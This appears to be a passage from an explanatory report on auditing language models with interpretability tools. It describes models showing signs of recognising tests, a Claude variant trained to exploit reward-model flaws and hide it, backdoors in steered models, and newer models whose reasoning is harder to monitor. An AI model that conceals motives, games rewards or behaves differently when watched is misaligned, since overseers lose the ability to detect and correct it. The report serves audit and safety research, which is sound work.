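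The audit also looked for evaluation awareness, meaning internal signs that a model recognises it is being tested. A model that refuses partly because a request looks like a test may refuse less often in real use than in tests. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the explanations contained such signs in 16 per cent of runs of a test for destructive coding, although Claude never mentioned a test in its output. The figure was 26 per cent on a standard set of programming problems and under 1 per cent in real conversations.

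These percentages are useful mainly for comparing one test with another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the explanations at 50 randomly chosen tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any explanation referred to a test. If each explanation had a 0.1 per cent chance of a false flag, they would flag about 5 per cent of transcripts by mistake. The method can also miss cases. In a blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than a search of Claude's written reasoning did, apparently because the 50 tokens often fell outside the passage that mentioned a test.

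As expected, the measure rose when the researchers steered Claude towards a representation of being tested and fell when they steered away from it. When they rewrote eleven tests to look more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same for each. An auditor of refusals could use the same check by making harmful requests more realistic and seeing whether the refusal rate falls with the measure.

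### Results on an auditing benchmark

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs help an auditor who does not know what to look for. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive. Its training had included invented documents about 52 supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It had learned to exploit 47 of them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent questioned the model, examined its activations and wrote a report. The audit succeeded if the report identified the common cause of the odd behaviours.

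Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the agent won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent without one. SAEs did not reliably help. They revealed features for individual habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected these habits, which was exploiting a reward model. The researchers had trained both the SAE and the NLA on general text that did not include the invented documents.

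The NLA had an advantage because its verbaliser began as a copy of the target model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented documents. An explanation that named the flaws might have drawn on that knowledge as well as on the activation. Such an explanation is still useful for discovering a motive, but it is weaker evidence that the motive was active at a particular token. The choice of layer also mattered, because NLAs trained on a later layer revealed individual habits but not the idea that connected them.

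A success rate of 15 per cent means a failed search is weak evidence of safety. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden motive. If the search never gives false alarms and finds a real motive 15 per cent of the time, a failed search lowers the estimate only to 8.6 per cent. Ten independent searches would find a real motive about 80 per cent of the time, but repeated searches with the same tool tend to fail in the same way.

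Compute limits the number of searches an auditor can run. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation it explains, so explaining every token in a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts. SAEs and linear probes need much less compute, so an auditor might use them to pick out the passages that deserve an explanation.

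### A shift towards immediate safety work

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring models for misaligned behaviour not mentioned in their output, and tracing unwanted behaviours to their causes. The team had mainly pursued the long-term goal of breaking models into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. It also continues basic research on how models reason and generalise.

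One reason is that written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is the growing number of incidents to investigate, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and systems.

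Investigators can explain a single incident without a complete list of features, because they have a particular transcript to test their explanation against. Certifying that a model has no other route to a harmful answer is much harder. Lindsey prioritises the kind of work that current tools do best, which leaves auditors without a way to establish completeness.

### What an audit report should state

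A report on refusal features needs enough detail for another auditor to repeat the work and judge how widely its conclusions apply. Prakash and colleagues' search on Llama can serve as an example.

| What to state | Entry for the Llama search |
|---|---|
| Units and dictionary | 110 features from public residual-stream SAEs, shortlisted by their closeness to one refusal direction |
| Prompts covered | 861 harmful requests, used for both the search and the test, with no role-play or multi-turn jailbreaks |
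| Controls | The same number of random active features on each prompt, which ended no refusals |
| Side effects | Loss on general documents rose from 2.46 to 3.35 |
| Recovery tests | None |
| Strongest claim supported | Relevance, on the prompts used in the search |

The entry for units should identify the layers, the dictionary's size and training text, and the number of features active at once. If the auditor tried several dictionaries, the report should give results for all of them, since a different setting can reduce the number of safety features from more than a thousand to none. Exact feature indices can go in a version for authorised reviewers.

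Auditors should report the number of prompts separately for each kind of harm and each language. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, ruling out a failure rate above 1 per cent on one subject takes about 300 randomly chosen requests without a failure. They should also report whether the model showed signs of recognising the test.

Controls can overturn an apparent success. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering along a direction from a published method for detecting hidden behaviour. This worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction based on the backdoor's trigger did better, but a user would not normally know the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers, so a report on side effects should include free-form answers as well as test scores.

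For recovery tests, the report should describe how hard the testers tried to bring the behaviour back, because "no recovery found" could follow ten prompts or a week of automated search. It should include the kinds of attack, the number of attempts, the largest activation change they allowed and any retraining.

The auditor should state the conditions under which the strongest claim holds, as in "relevant to refusal on these requests at this intervention strength". Relevance, specificity, completeness, robustness and removal each need an entry. Where the auditor ran no suitable test, the entry should read "not tested", because a reader could take a blank to mean that the model passed.
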